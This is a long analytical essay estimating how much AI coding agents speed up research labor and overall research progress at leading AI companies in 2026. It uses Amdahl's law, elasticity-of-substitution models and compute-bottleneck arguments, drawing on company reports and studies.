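Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 80% of its merged code, but this figure has the same limitation, since people still have to direct and review that code. The amount of code merged is somewhat more informative. Anthropic (2026) reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

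The two figures are hard to reconcile. If code volume is 8 times its 2024 level and people write 20% of it, they are writing 1.6 times as much code themselves as they did then, on top of reviewing the rest (illustrative arithmetic). That seems unlikely for engineers who mostly direct Claude. The AI share may be well above 80%, or Anthropic may count code differently for the two figures.

Kwa (2026) works out what an eightfold rise in code would imply for research. Thomas Kwa is a researcher at METR, and he says that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. He assumes that coding filled half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI speeds up nothing else. In the simplest version, research output depends on the amount of code and the amount of other work, each raised to the power of its share of time:

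labor speedup = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This formula fixes how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Kwa then varies it. Growth in code equals the hourly speedup in coding multiplied by the change in time spent coding, so the same eightfold rise can come from very different working weeks:

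| Elasticity of substitution | Hourly speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labor speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If researchers produce eight times as much code, the task speedup for coding could be anything from 4 to 23, depending on how well code substitutes for other work. When code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to the other work that is holding them back, so they can only produce that much code if AI makes coding extremely fast. They need much less help per hour when code is a good substitute, because they spend nearly all their time on it. The labor speedup is almost the same in every case, partly by luck, because eightfold growth is close to the 7.4-fold growth at which the labor speedup is least sensitive to the elasticity of substitution.

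AI probably also helps more with code that matters less. Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes and assumes that AI speeds up work on high-stakes code much less. In the cases he finds plausible, work on low-stakes code goes 9 to 45 times faster, work on high-stakes code goes only 2.1 to 3.6 times faster, and the labor speedup drops to between 2.3 and 2.7.

These estimates treat a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line written by hand in 2024. In METR's first trial, ten developers had both tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it wasn't, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval). Adjusting by a middle value of 1.83, which Kwa calls "sketchy", reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold and the labor speedup to about 2. Wordiness is unlikely to explain much more of the rise, because AI was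 already writing most of the code in late 2025, and code per person still went from 2.5 times the old level then to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to 8 times.

Useless code is harder to correct for. Kwa says that people at METR now produce a lot of software they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that maps the dependencies between a project's tasks. His model partly accounts for this by giving each additional piece of code less value than the last. But it also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and they may not, because writing code with AI can be fun. He estimates a labor speedup of about 2.5 at Anthropic from coding agents alone. That figure already includes work that AI did not touch, so using it as a task speedup in the chain of estimates would account for manual work twice.

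### A range for late 2026

For coding tasks at the leading companies, a reasonable estimate of the task speedup in late 2026 is 2x to 8x, with 4x as a working figure. No study has measured this speedup directly. The estimate comes from two rough calculations. Both assume, as Kwa's simplest case does, that coding used to take up half of the working week and that no other work got faster.

The lower part of the range comes from METR's survey. Its value questions covered a whole month's work, so the answers of 1.4 to 2 are closer to a labor speedup than to a task speedup. Inverting Kwa's formula converts them to a coding speedup of 2 to 4. Anthropic's code volume implies a speedup of 4.4 after correcting for wordiness, or 8 without the correction.

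Both ends of the range could be wrong. If people in 2026 still overstate their gains as much as the developers did in 2025, the survey would support a coding speedup of no more than 1.8. But the survey dates from early in the year, and OpenAI's agents have since doubled their success rate on short tasks, even if some of the doubling comes from a change in the mix of tasks. The upper end is based on researchers spending as much of their time coding as before. If they now spend most of that time on other work, AI may be speeding up coding by far more than 8 times, though mostly on code of little importance. Self-reported twelvefold gains deserve very little weight.

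There is little evidence on speedups outside coding. Kwa assumes a speedup of 1.3 to see what difference it would make. OpenAI's success rates suggest that this is too low for monitoring runs and answering technical questions. It may be too high for choosing what to work on, since planning was only a minimal share of what agents wrote at OpenAI.

A trial inside an AI company would narrow the range of estimates most. The company could randomly assign researchers to work with or without AI for a month at a time, instead of task by task. This would avoid the problem of timing tasks when a researcher runs several agents at once, and managers could rate the value of each month's work without knowing who had AI. METR has suggested something similar for its own survey, in which some respondents would actually lose their AI tools for a month. Such a trial would be expensive, and more so every year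 as people lose more by going without AI.

Companies could publish other evidence much sooner. If Anthropic disclosed the share of time its researchers now spend coding, outsiders could tell which row of Kwa's table is closest to the truth. A sample of its code from before and after, compared by function instead of length, would replace the guess about wordiness. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would help separate useful output from volume. OpenAI could report success rates for a fixed mix of tasks, along with the minutes researchers spend on instructions and checking. It already sorts its agents' work by type, so the fixed mix should need no new data.

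## Allowing for the research tasks that people still do

A fourfold speedup in coding makes a research team much less than four times as productive, because coding fills only part of the week. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers that could spread only part of a program across several processors, and it applies equally well to people who can hand only part of their work to AI.

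Take the work that a team used to finish in a week without AI. Suppose that AI makes some tasks s times as fast, that these tasks used to fill a share p of the week, and that everything else takes as long as before. The faster tasks now need p/s of a week and the rest still needs 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

labor speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the old week that AI speeds up (p) | Task speedup (s) | Labor speedup (illustrative) | Share of the new week that goes to manual tasks |
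|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 3.6 | 71% |
| 0.8 | unlimited | 5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 53% |

When p is 0.8, going from a fourfold speedup to an unlimited one only doubles the overall speedup, from 2.5 to 5, because people still do a fifth of the old week's work manually. Extending a tenfold speedup from 80% of the old week to 90% raises the overall speedup by almost half, because it halves the manual time. Once AI is several times faster at a task, a team usually gains more by giving it other tasks than by making it even faster at that one.

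A 2x to 8x speedup in coding at the leading companies gives a labor speedup of 1.3 to 1.8 if coding used to fill half of the week, and further progress in coding alone could not raise it above 2. A forecaster can include smaller gains in other tasks by dividing each task's share of the old week by its speedup, adding up the results, and then dividing 1 by the total. For illustration, if coding goes four times as fast and the other half of the week goes 1.3 times as fast, the labor speedup is 2.0 instead of 1.6.

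### Measuring the share in the old working week

The share p has to describe the work week before AI, because the formula compares that week with the new one. If AI cuts coding from 20 hours of a 40-hour week to 5, coding fills only a fifth of the 25 hours that remain. A manager who takes p from today's timesheets would get a labor speedup of 1.2, when the true figure is 1.6. The error grows as AI improves, because faster coding fills less of the week.

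Today's timesheets are still useful, but they need a different formula. If q is the share of the current week spent on the tasks that now go faster, and s is how many times faster they go, the labor speedup is (1 − q) + q × s. This assumes the team still does its tasks in the old proportions. With q at 20% and s at 4, the speedup is 1.6.

Taking p from the share of code that AI writes causes the opposite error and overstates the labor speedup. Using Anthropic's figure of over 80%, p would be about 0.8, and a fourfold task speedup would give a labor speedup of 2.5. But if coding took half of the old week and AI now writes 80% of the code, AI has taken over roughly 40% of the old week, so p is about 0.4 and the labor speedup is only 1.4 (illustrative arithmetic).

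Counting the tasks that AI can do is no safer a way to estimate p, because some tasks take more time than others. According to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026), Epoch AI has proposed splitting the work of an AI company into more than 60 tasks. If AI could do 45 out of 60 tasks, but the other 15 had filled half of the week, p would be only 0.5.

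### Weak links and the strictness of the law

Amdahl's law resembles the limit that Aghion and colleagues found for research, and economists call the tasks that cause this limit weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than they had in the 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. Jones uses radiology as an example of a whole job that combines tasks computers can do with tasks people still do. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are more of them today, and they are paid more, because they do more than read scans.

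*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents a formal model in which total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task, however abundant the others become. How much this limit constrains output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Amdahl's law sets this elasticity to zero because it treats every project as needing coding and other work in fixed proportions. Real teams can substitute one task for another to some extent. For example, a researcher who can easily run five experiments may not need to think as hard about which one to run.

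Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a formula that covers both cases. He writes it for research budgets. For working time it becomes:

labor speedup = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and setting it to 0 gives Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the result approaches s^p, which is the simple formula that Kwa applied to Anthropic's code. If coding filled half of the old week, the formula gives these labor speedups (illustrative arithmetic):

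| Coding speedup | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| unlimited | 2 | 4 | no limit |

The value of σ makes little difference for a fourfold speedup, but it determines the answer for a forecast about near-perfect coding agents. Benjamin Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields in which the median corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. Those estimates are based on differences between people on research teams, not on machines, so they are only a rough guide to AI. In his example, a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines progresses 2.25 times as fast when the machines become infinitely good. Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at 1.5 times.

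The formula also assumes people can move to the work that remains. Imagine a team of ten engineers who write code and ten scientists who choose experiments and interpret the results, and suppose AI makes coding four times as fast. If everybody can do everything, four people can handle the coding while sixteen do the rest, and the team gets 1.6 times as much done even if coding and the other work must stay in the same proportion. If the proportion is fixed and the engineers can't do the scientists' work, the team gets no more done than before, because the scientists are no faster.

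A team whose engineers can't switch tasks would still reach a speedup of 1.6 if σ were 0.5, which happens to match Amdahl's law. The law therefore underestimates the speedup for a team that can both move its engineers between tasks and substitute one kind of work for another, and overestimates it for a team that can do neither.

It also overstates the speedup if AI adds manual work. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, warns that tasks without AI help may take longer when an organization hasn't adapted its routines to AI output. Fletcher, in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution*, reports that checking AI results takes time that his earlier projects did not need. He had always reviewed the work of coauthors and assistants, but AI makes new kinds of errors in unexpected places. As an illustration, suppose that 20 hours of coding become four times as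 fast, but the 20 hours of other work now take 24. The labor speedup falls from 1.6 to 1.4. A forecaster should add only the checking time that the task speedup leaves out, which is mostly time spent by colleagues.

### Work that OpenAI's agents still fail at

The success rates OpenAI reports for its agents give some idea of which research tasks people still do. The agents' rate is 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for serving models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a news report on the same findings, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

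Agents do well at monitoring, which is mostly not coding, but usually fail at writing code for serving models, so these success rates don't divide neatly between coding and other work. A common shortcut is to assume that AI speeds up only coding, and that coding takes half of the week. This includes some coding that agents do badly and leaves out other work that they do well, though the two errors may partly cancel. The tasks that researchers keep for themselves are probably harder for agents, so the success rate across all research tasks would be lower.

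Irtafax reports that in the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. People at the company still set priorities, evaluate experimental results and decide which ideas to scale up.

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the core ideas behind its two latest flagship models. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and said that models had helped implement the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring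 credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

This evidence is weak because it comes from people judging their own contributions, and they have reasons to remember their own ideas better than an agent's suggestions. The ideas they named are also the ones that worked. Still, the evidence fits with what some staff told OpenAI, which is that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

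Amdahl's law is a poor model for this kind of task. Choosing what to test might take 5% of a researcher's week, so if only time mattered, it would cap the labor speedup at 20x. But a poor choice wastes all the coding and monitoring that follow from it. OpenAI describes model development as a series of steps that must all go right, from designing an improvement to catching bugs and adding the successful ideas to the main training run.

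Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, similarly models research productivity as the product of four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and running them. A product has no ceiling, so this model is less pessimistic than Amdahl's law when every stage improves or holds steady, but more pessimistic when AI makes one stage worse. For illustration, if a team with AI tests four times as many ideas but the share worth testing falls to a third of its previous level, the team becomes about 1.3 times as productive. A team can avoid that loss by leaving the choice of ideas to people, as OpenAI largely does.

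### Shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents can take over that choice. Most benchmarks for AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as the training speed of a small model, and a program checks the result. They don't test whether the agent can decide which hypotheses are worth testing or notice when an approach has failed. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but conference reviewing is erratic. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

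Kirgis and colleagues avoided both problems with what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, gave each question to an agent, and had one of the paper's authors grade the result as a conference reviewer would. The agent could not look up the answer, and the grader had already spent months on the question. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments, and full access to the web.

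The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. Both papers still failed, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence and that the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. They proposed directions much like those of the original authors, then dismissed them after testing on small or synthetic datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their automated reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for the reasons that the human reviewers later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

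They also used their resources poorly. R&D World reports that the two runs spent $1,130 and $1,235, and that one agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced nearly all the same failures, but this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours unused.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have favored their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, that they are known for a particular position in the debate over recursive self-improvement, but they recruited collaborators who did not all share it. The grades are low enough that modest bias would not change the verdict. The study's age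 is a bigger problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

The study is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could not run a research project alone. It is weaker evidence about the labor speedup in a partly automated company, where a researcher can step in. Somebody who looked at the results after ten hours could have told the agents to use better data or return to the more ambitious question. If an hour of such advice a day had been enough for the projects to succeed, agents that failed alone would have saved their supervisors weeks of engineering. Nobody has run the evaluation with a daily hour of advice, and forecasters would learn more from that version than from another fully autonomous run.

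### More code and more review

A software company's attempt to double its output shows how manual work can limit the gains from AI even when AI writes nearly all the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools, so the paper treats the firm's results as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

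By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, but output per engineer was only then approaching double. Amdahl's law would have predicted a 5.3-fold increase with a tenfold task speedup and p, the share of working time spent on the tasks AI speeds up, at 0.9. This comparison is loose because the share of pull requests is the wrong measure of p, but forecasters who rely on such shares make the same mistake.

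When He and colleagues compared each of several hundred developers with their own earlier output, they found that output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. With stricter controls for the calendar month, the gain was 1.5-fold. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. There was almost no gain in old parts of the codebase. Another study they cite, of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most.

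The number of pull requests per reviewer at the firm doubled. If engineers had been spending a tenth of their time on review, ten times as many pull requests would fill their whole week. The firm avoided this limit by letting automated tools review more of the code, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Engineers reversed or repaired merged changes about as often as before, which suggests that the lighter review did little visible harm.

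That conclusion would be less safe for an AI company's research code. Users often complain about a bug in a product, but a bug in an experiment can produce a plausible result that nobody has reason to question. It also takes more work to get from a merged pull request to a finding, so even a real doubling in merged pull requests could lead to a smaller increase in findings.

### A labor speedup for late 2026

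OpenAI has published one figure that bears directly on the labor speedup. It asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. As an illustration, if 60% of a team with agents does as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply the team's work by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This estimate already allows for the tasks that people still do, because the question covers the team's whole output.

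The true figure could be lower. People answering a hypothetical question would probably imagine losing their least productive colleagues, and a team that has reorganized around agents would do worse in its first three months without them than a team that never had any. But the answer is close to the 1.6 to 2.0 that a fourfold coding speedup gives for any σ between 0 and 1, and within the 1.4 to 2 range from METR's survey about the value of people's work.

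A labor speedup of 1.7, with a range of 1.3 to 2.5, is a reasonable working figure for the leading companies in late 2026. The low end corresponds to a coding speedup of 2 and no speedup on other tasks, and the high end is Kwa's estimate for Anthropic. The 1.7 figure is a judgment based on weak and partly overlapping evidence, not a published estimate.

### How far the manual share can shrink

Critics of these calculations reply that p keeps growing, so a ceiling based on today's manual tasks will soon be out of date. Economic history supports them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is preliminary and depends on an AI system's account of which tasks businesses automated and when. But it suggests,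 as Amdahl's law does, that most of the gain comes from giving machines more tasks.

Recent evidence from AI companies supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short tasks between March and October 2026. Within a single model generation, pretraining researchers there went from crediting people with every core idea to giving Codex some of the credit. One researcher told the company he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the company's category for the ability to speed up AI development. That rating is about what the model can do and doesn't measure how much of people's working time it has replaced.

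If the share of the old work week that AI speeds up (p) grew steadily, the labor speedup would rise faster and faster. For illustration, with a fourfold task speedup, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the labor speedup from 1.6 to 1.8, while raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 2.5 to 3.1.

The expansion may not stay steady if gains from reasoning RL flatten. Reasoning RL works best where a computer can check the answer, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress on research tasks of that kind, such as making existing systems more efficient. They leave open how soon better training could fix the failures of judgment in their study. Launching training runs and writing serving code are largely checkable, so agents could take over much more of that work even with slower gains from RL. Choosing research directions and recognizing dead ends are hard to check because the answer may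 take months to arrive. If tasks like these filled 30% of the old week and stayed manual, p would stop at 0.7, and with a fourfold task speedup the labor speedup would level off at about 2.1.

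## Allowing for limited experiment compute

A research staff that gets 1.7 times as much done has more ideas to test, but its company has no more chips to test them on, so some of the extra work has to wait. The research speedup is therefore smaller than the labor speedup. How much smaller depends on how well extra work by people and AI can make up for a shortage of experiments.

One of the five AI researchers interviewed by the research organization Forethought for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August 2026, the number of chips assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and RL on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers also had other runs ready, though these may have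 been less valuable.

### How much compute experiments take

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and about $500 million of that, or a tenth, went to final training runs, according to Denain and Wu. The other $4.5 billion, in which Epoch AI included the trial runs that prepare for a final run, also paid for experiments at many scales, AI-generated training data and models that OpenAI never released. Two smaller Chinese companies published their compute spending when they went public, and final runs took about 23% of it at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

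A company short of experiment compute therefore can't gain much by cutting final runs. If OpenAI had canceled all of its final runs in 2024, it would have had only 11% more compute for everything else (illustrative arithmetic). A company in this position has to buy more chips with its revenue, take some away from customers, or learn more from each experiment.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That growth doesn't count toward the research speedup, which compares the same company with and without AI's help on the same number of chips.

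These are shares of spending, and a dollar buys less computation for experiments than for final runs. Chips sit idle while researchers debug, restart failed jobs or decide what to run next. AI could recover some of that idle time.

### Combining labor and compute

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it is:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

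R is research effort, L is research labor and E is experiment compute, each measured as a multiple of its level without AI's help. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters at the starting point. If a is 0.5, a 1% rise in labor from there raises research effort by about 0.5%.

ρ sets how easily labor and compute can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). It applies here to labor and chips, whereas the σ in Benjamin Jones's formula applied to different kinds of work.

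When ρ is above 0, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is below 0, they are complements, and L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so research effort cannot exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ) while compute stays fixed. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes L^a × E^(1 − a), so each doubling of labor multiplies research effort by the same factor.

Suppose that a is 0.5, ρ is −0.4, and labor doubles while compute stays the same. Then L^ρ is 2^−0.4, or 0.758. Averaging this with 1, the value for compute, gives 0.879, and raising that to the power of 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives a research speedup of 1.38. With unlimited labor, the labor term falls to zero, which leaves a maximum speedup of 0.5^−2.5, or about 5.7. If ρ is −0.2 instead, the maximum is 32.

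| ρ | σ | Labor × 1.7 | Labor × 2 | Labor × 10 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.29 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.41 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 1.33 | 1.47 | 4.6 | no limit |

The table gives illustrative research speedups, calculated with a at 0.5 and compute fixed. At a labor speedup of 1.7, the weight a matters much more than ρ, which makes almost no difference. With ρ at −0.4, the research speedup is 1.16 if a is 0.3 and 1.43 if a is 0.7.

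The published debate is about AI that does all of the research, which would multiply labor many times over, so most of it focuses on ρ. For partial automation, ρ matters only if σ is close to zero, in which case extra labor adds almost nothing without extra compute.

### The argument from factories

Epoch AI based its case for a compute bottleneck on evidence from manufacturing. A 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US factories at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows of no good estimate for AI research, but argues that if labor and compute were as complementary there as labor and capital are in factories, acceleration from better software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson quotes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks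 Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Davidson replies that a ρ of −0.4 absurdly implies that trillions of researchers far more intelligent than any person could speed up algorithmic progress only about sixfold. He finds any limit below tenfold implausible, because so much labor could improve every part of the software, design much better experiments and test ideas at smaller scales, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

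His most important objection is that researchers can improve AI in several ways and can choose whichever needs the least compute. If large experiments need too much compute, they can work on the software that lets a finished model use tools, or on better training data. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Even so, he gives only a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

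Some of his other objections matter less for partial automation. He argues that the economic estimates shouldn't be applied to a thousandfold increase in labor, because they come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. A labor speedup of 1.7 is within that range. He also notes that factory data show the effect of adding workers, but not of having smarter ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. But the agents of 2026 mostly add labor, and their judgment is still worse than that of the people they help.

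Davidson also says that inputs become easier to substitute over the long run, as organizations find ways to use whatever is plentiful. He expects AI researchers to reorganize in this way within days or weeks. In a partly automated company, people would have to do the reorganizing, so a forecast for the next year or two should rely more on short-run estimates of substitutability, which tend to be lower.

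### Two estimates from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ using data from AI companies instead of factories. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. If so, when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy σ% more compute per employee.

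Compute became much cheaper over those years, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of research spending rose. Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. This gave an elasticity (σ) of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company also ran more frontier-sized experiments.

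An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both answers. Over several years, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company buys 100 times as much of it per employee. A tenfold fall in the relative price has led to a hundredfold rise in the quantity bought, so σ is 2. But the company's largest training run has also grown a thousandfold. An experiment of that size now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only a tenth as many per employee. Measured this way, a hundredfold rise in the relative price has led to a tenfold fall in quantity, so σ is 0.5.

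Whitfill and Wu don't firmly choose between the two versions. The version with raw compute has better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely.

The data are poor for both versions. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses based on job postings and salary websites. The largest problem is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI notes that the report listed $3 billion to "train models" and $1 billion of "research compute amortization", with no clear boundary between them. The $3 billion probably includes many experiments, since Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs cost only $500 million.

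Using the wrong ratio of research compute to training compute wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed the same over time, because the method uses changes rather than levels. But assuming a constant ratio undermines the version with frontier-sized experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of these experiments never changes, so the regression only measures how headcount varied. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that, for this reason, the estimate "could be badly wrong".

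The study's margin of error is also wide. After allowing for uncertainty in the data, a 95% interval (calculated from the published error) reaches a σ of about 0.7, the same as the estimate for factories. The study is weak evidence for either extreme, but it shows what the answer depends on.

### Whether useful experiments must grow with the frontier

If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, better algorithms reduce the compute each test needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more tests every year. But if a test has to be, say, 1% of the size of the next training run to be informative, it will need more compute as training runs grow.

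Davidson argues that AI progress can't depend on near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of these experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, and he says it hasn't. But the leading companies may not have run fewer, since their research budgets grew along with their training runs.

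The researchers Forethought interviewed were divided. Small tests are already standard practice, but some methods work only at scale. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-2, even though it worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, a company that tested it only on GPT-2 would have rejected a useful method.

A model of research over time shows how much this matters when the number of chips stays constant:

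growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × (A^κ × E)^(1 − a) × L^a

A is algorithmic efficiency, c is a constant, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. κ sets how much less compute a useful test needs as algorithms improve. It is 1 if doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful tests, and 0 if those tests have to grow in step with frontier models.

For example, suppose a is 0.5, β is 1, and labor is also constant. By the time efficiency has tripled, its growth rate has fallen to a third of its initial value if κ is 0, but only to 58% if κ is 1. Growth still slows when tests need less compute, but it slows less. A forecaster who estimates the returns to research effort from past spending on chips should not add this benefit again, because past progress already includes it.

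Extra research labor may be worth more after the flattening than it was during the rapid scaling of RL, because experiment compute may limit it less. While RL compute was growing as much as a thousandfold a year, a test at 1% of the size of a frontier RL run needed far more compute every few months, and no company's experiment compute could grow that fast. Once RL compute grows only as fast as total training compute, a company can keep the number of such tests roughly steady.

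### How labor can save compute

In the March 2024 interviews, Forethought asked the researchers to imagine that AI had replaced their company's whole staff, with 30 copies for each employee. Each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, so the company had 900 times as much labor. Compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on separate chips. The researchers thought progress might then be 2 to 20 times as fast, but they stressed how uncertain they were.

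If a is 0.5, a speedup of 2 from 900 times the labor implies a ρ of about −1, and a speedup of 20 implies about −0.07 (illustrative arithmetic). The five people interviewed in the field therefore disagreed about as widely as the economic estimates of ρ, which range from −1.2 to −0.15. The five came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

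Their detailed answers are more useful for partial automation, because some of the savings they describe don't need a fully automated company. The table gives their estimates of how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, except for the last column, which covers the whole project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller tests where possible | Better priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
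| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs | about as much as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster | little effect |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

Much of the disagreement about bugs is over what counts as a bug. Coding errors waste little compute in large runs because researchers usually catch them at a smaller scale first. A misguided research question can waste the whole experiment, and one researcher expected a large gain from avoiding such questions entirely. Opinions also differed on how much improving experiment design would help. One person's gut reaction was that near-optimal experiments would not be much better than those competent researchers already run. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing experiments better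 could help a great deal.

Faster coding most clearly helps with small experiments. According to the researchers, writing the code usually limits small experiments, while chips limit large ones. AI that writes code therefore makes it possible to run many more small experiments with little extra compute, which is useful as long as the results hold at larger scales.

Stopping failing runs early may be the easiest way for a partly automated company to save compute. As an invented example, suppose a team tests ten ideas at 100 chip-days each, and an agent stops seven of the runs a fifth of the way through. The team then uses 440 chip-days instead of 1,000, so the same chips can test about 2.3 times as many ideas. Of the tasks for which OpenAI has published its agents' success rates, the agents already do best at monitoring runs. But some methods do worse at first and overtake the others later,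 and the team would miss those.

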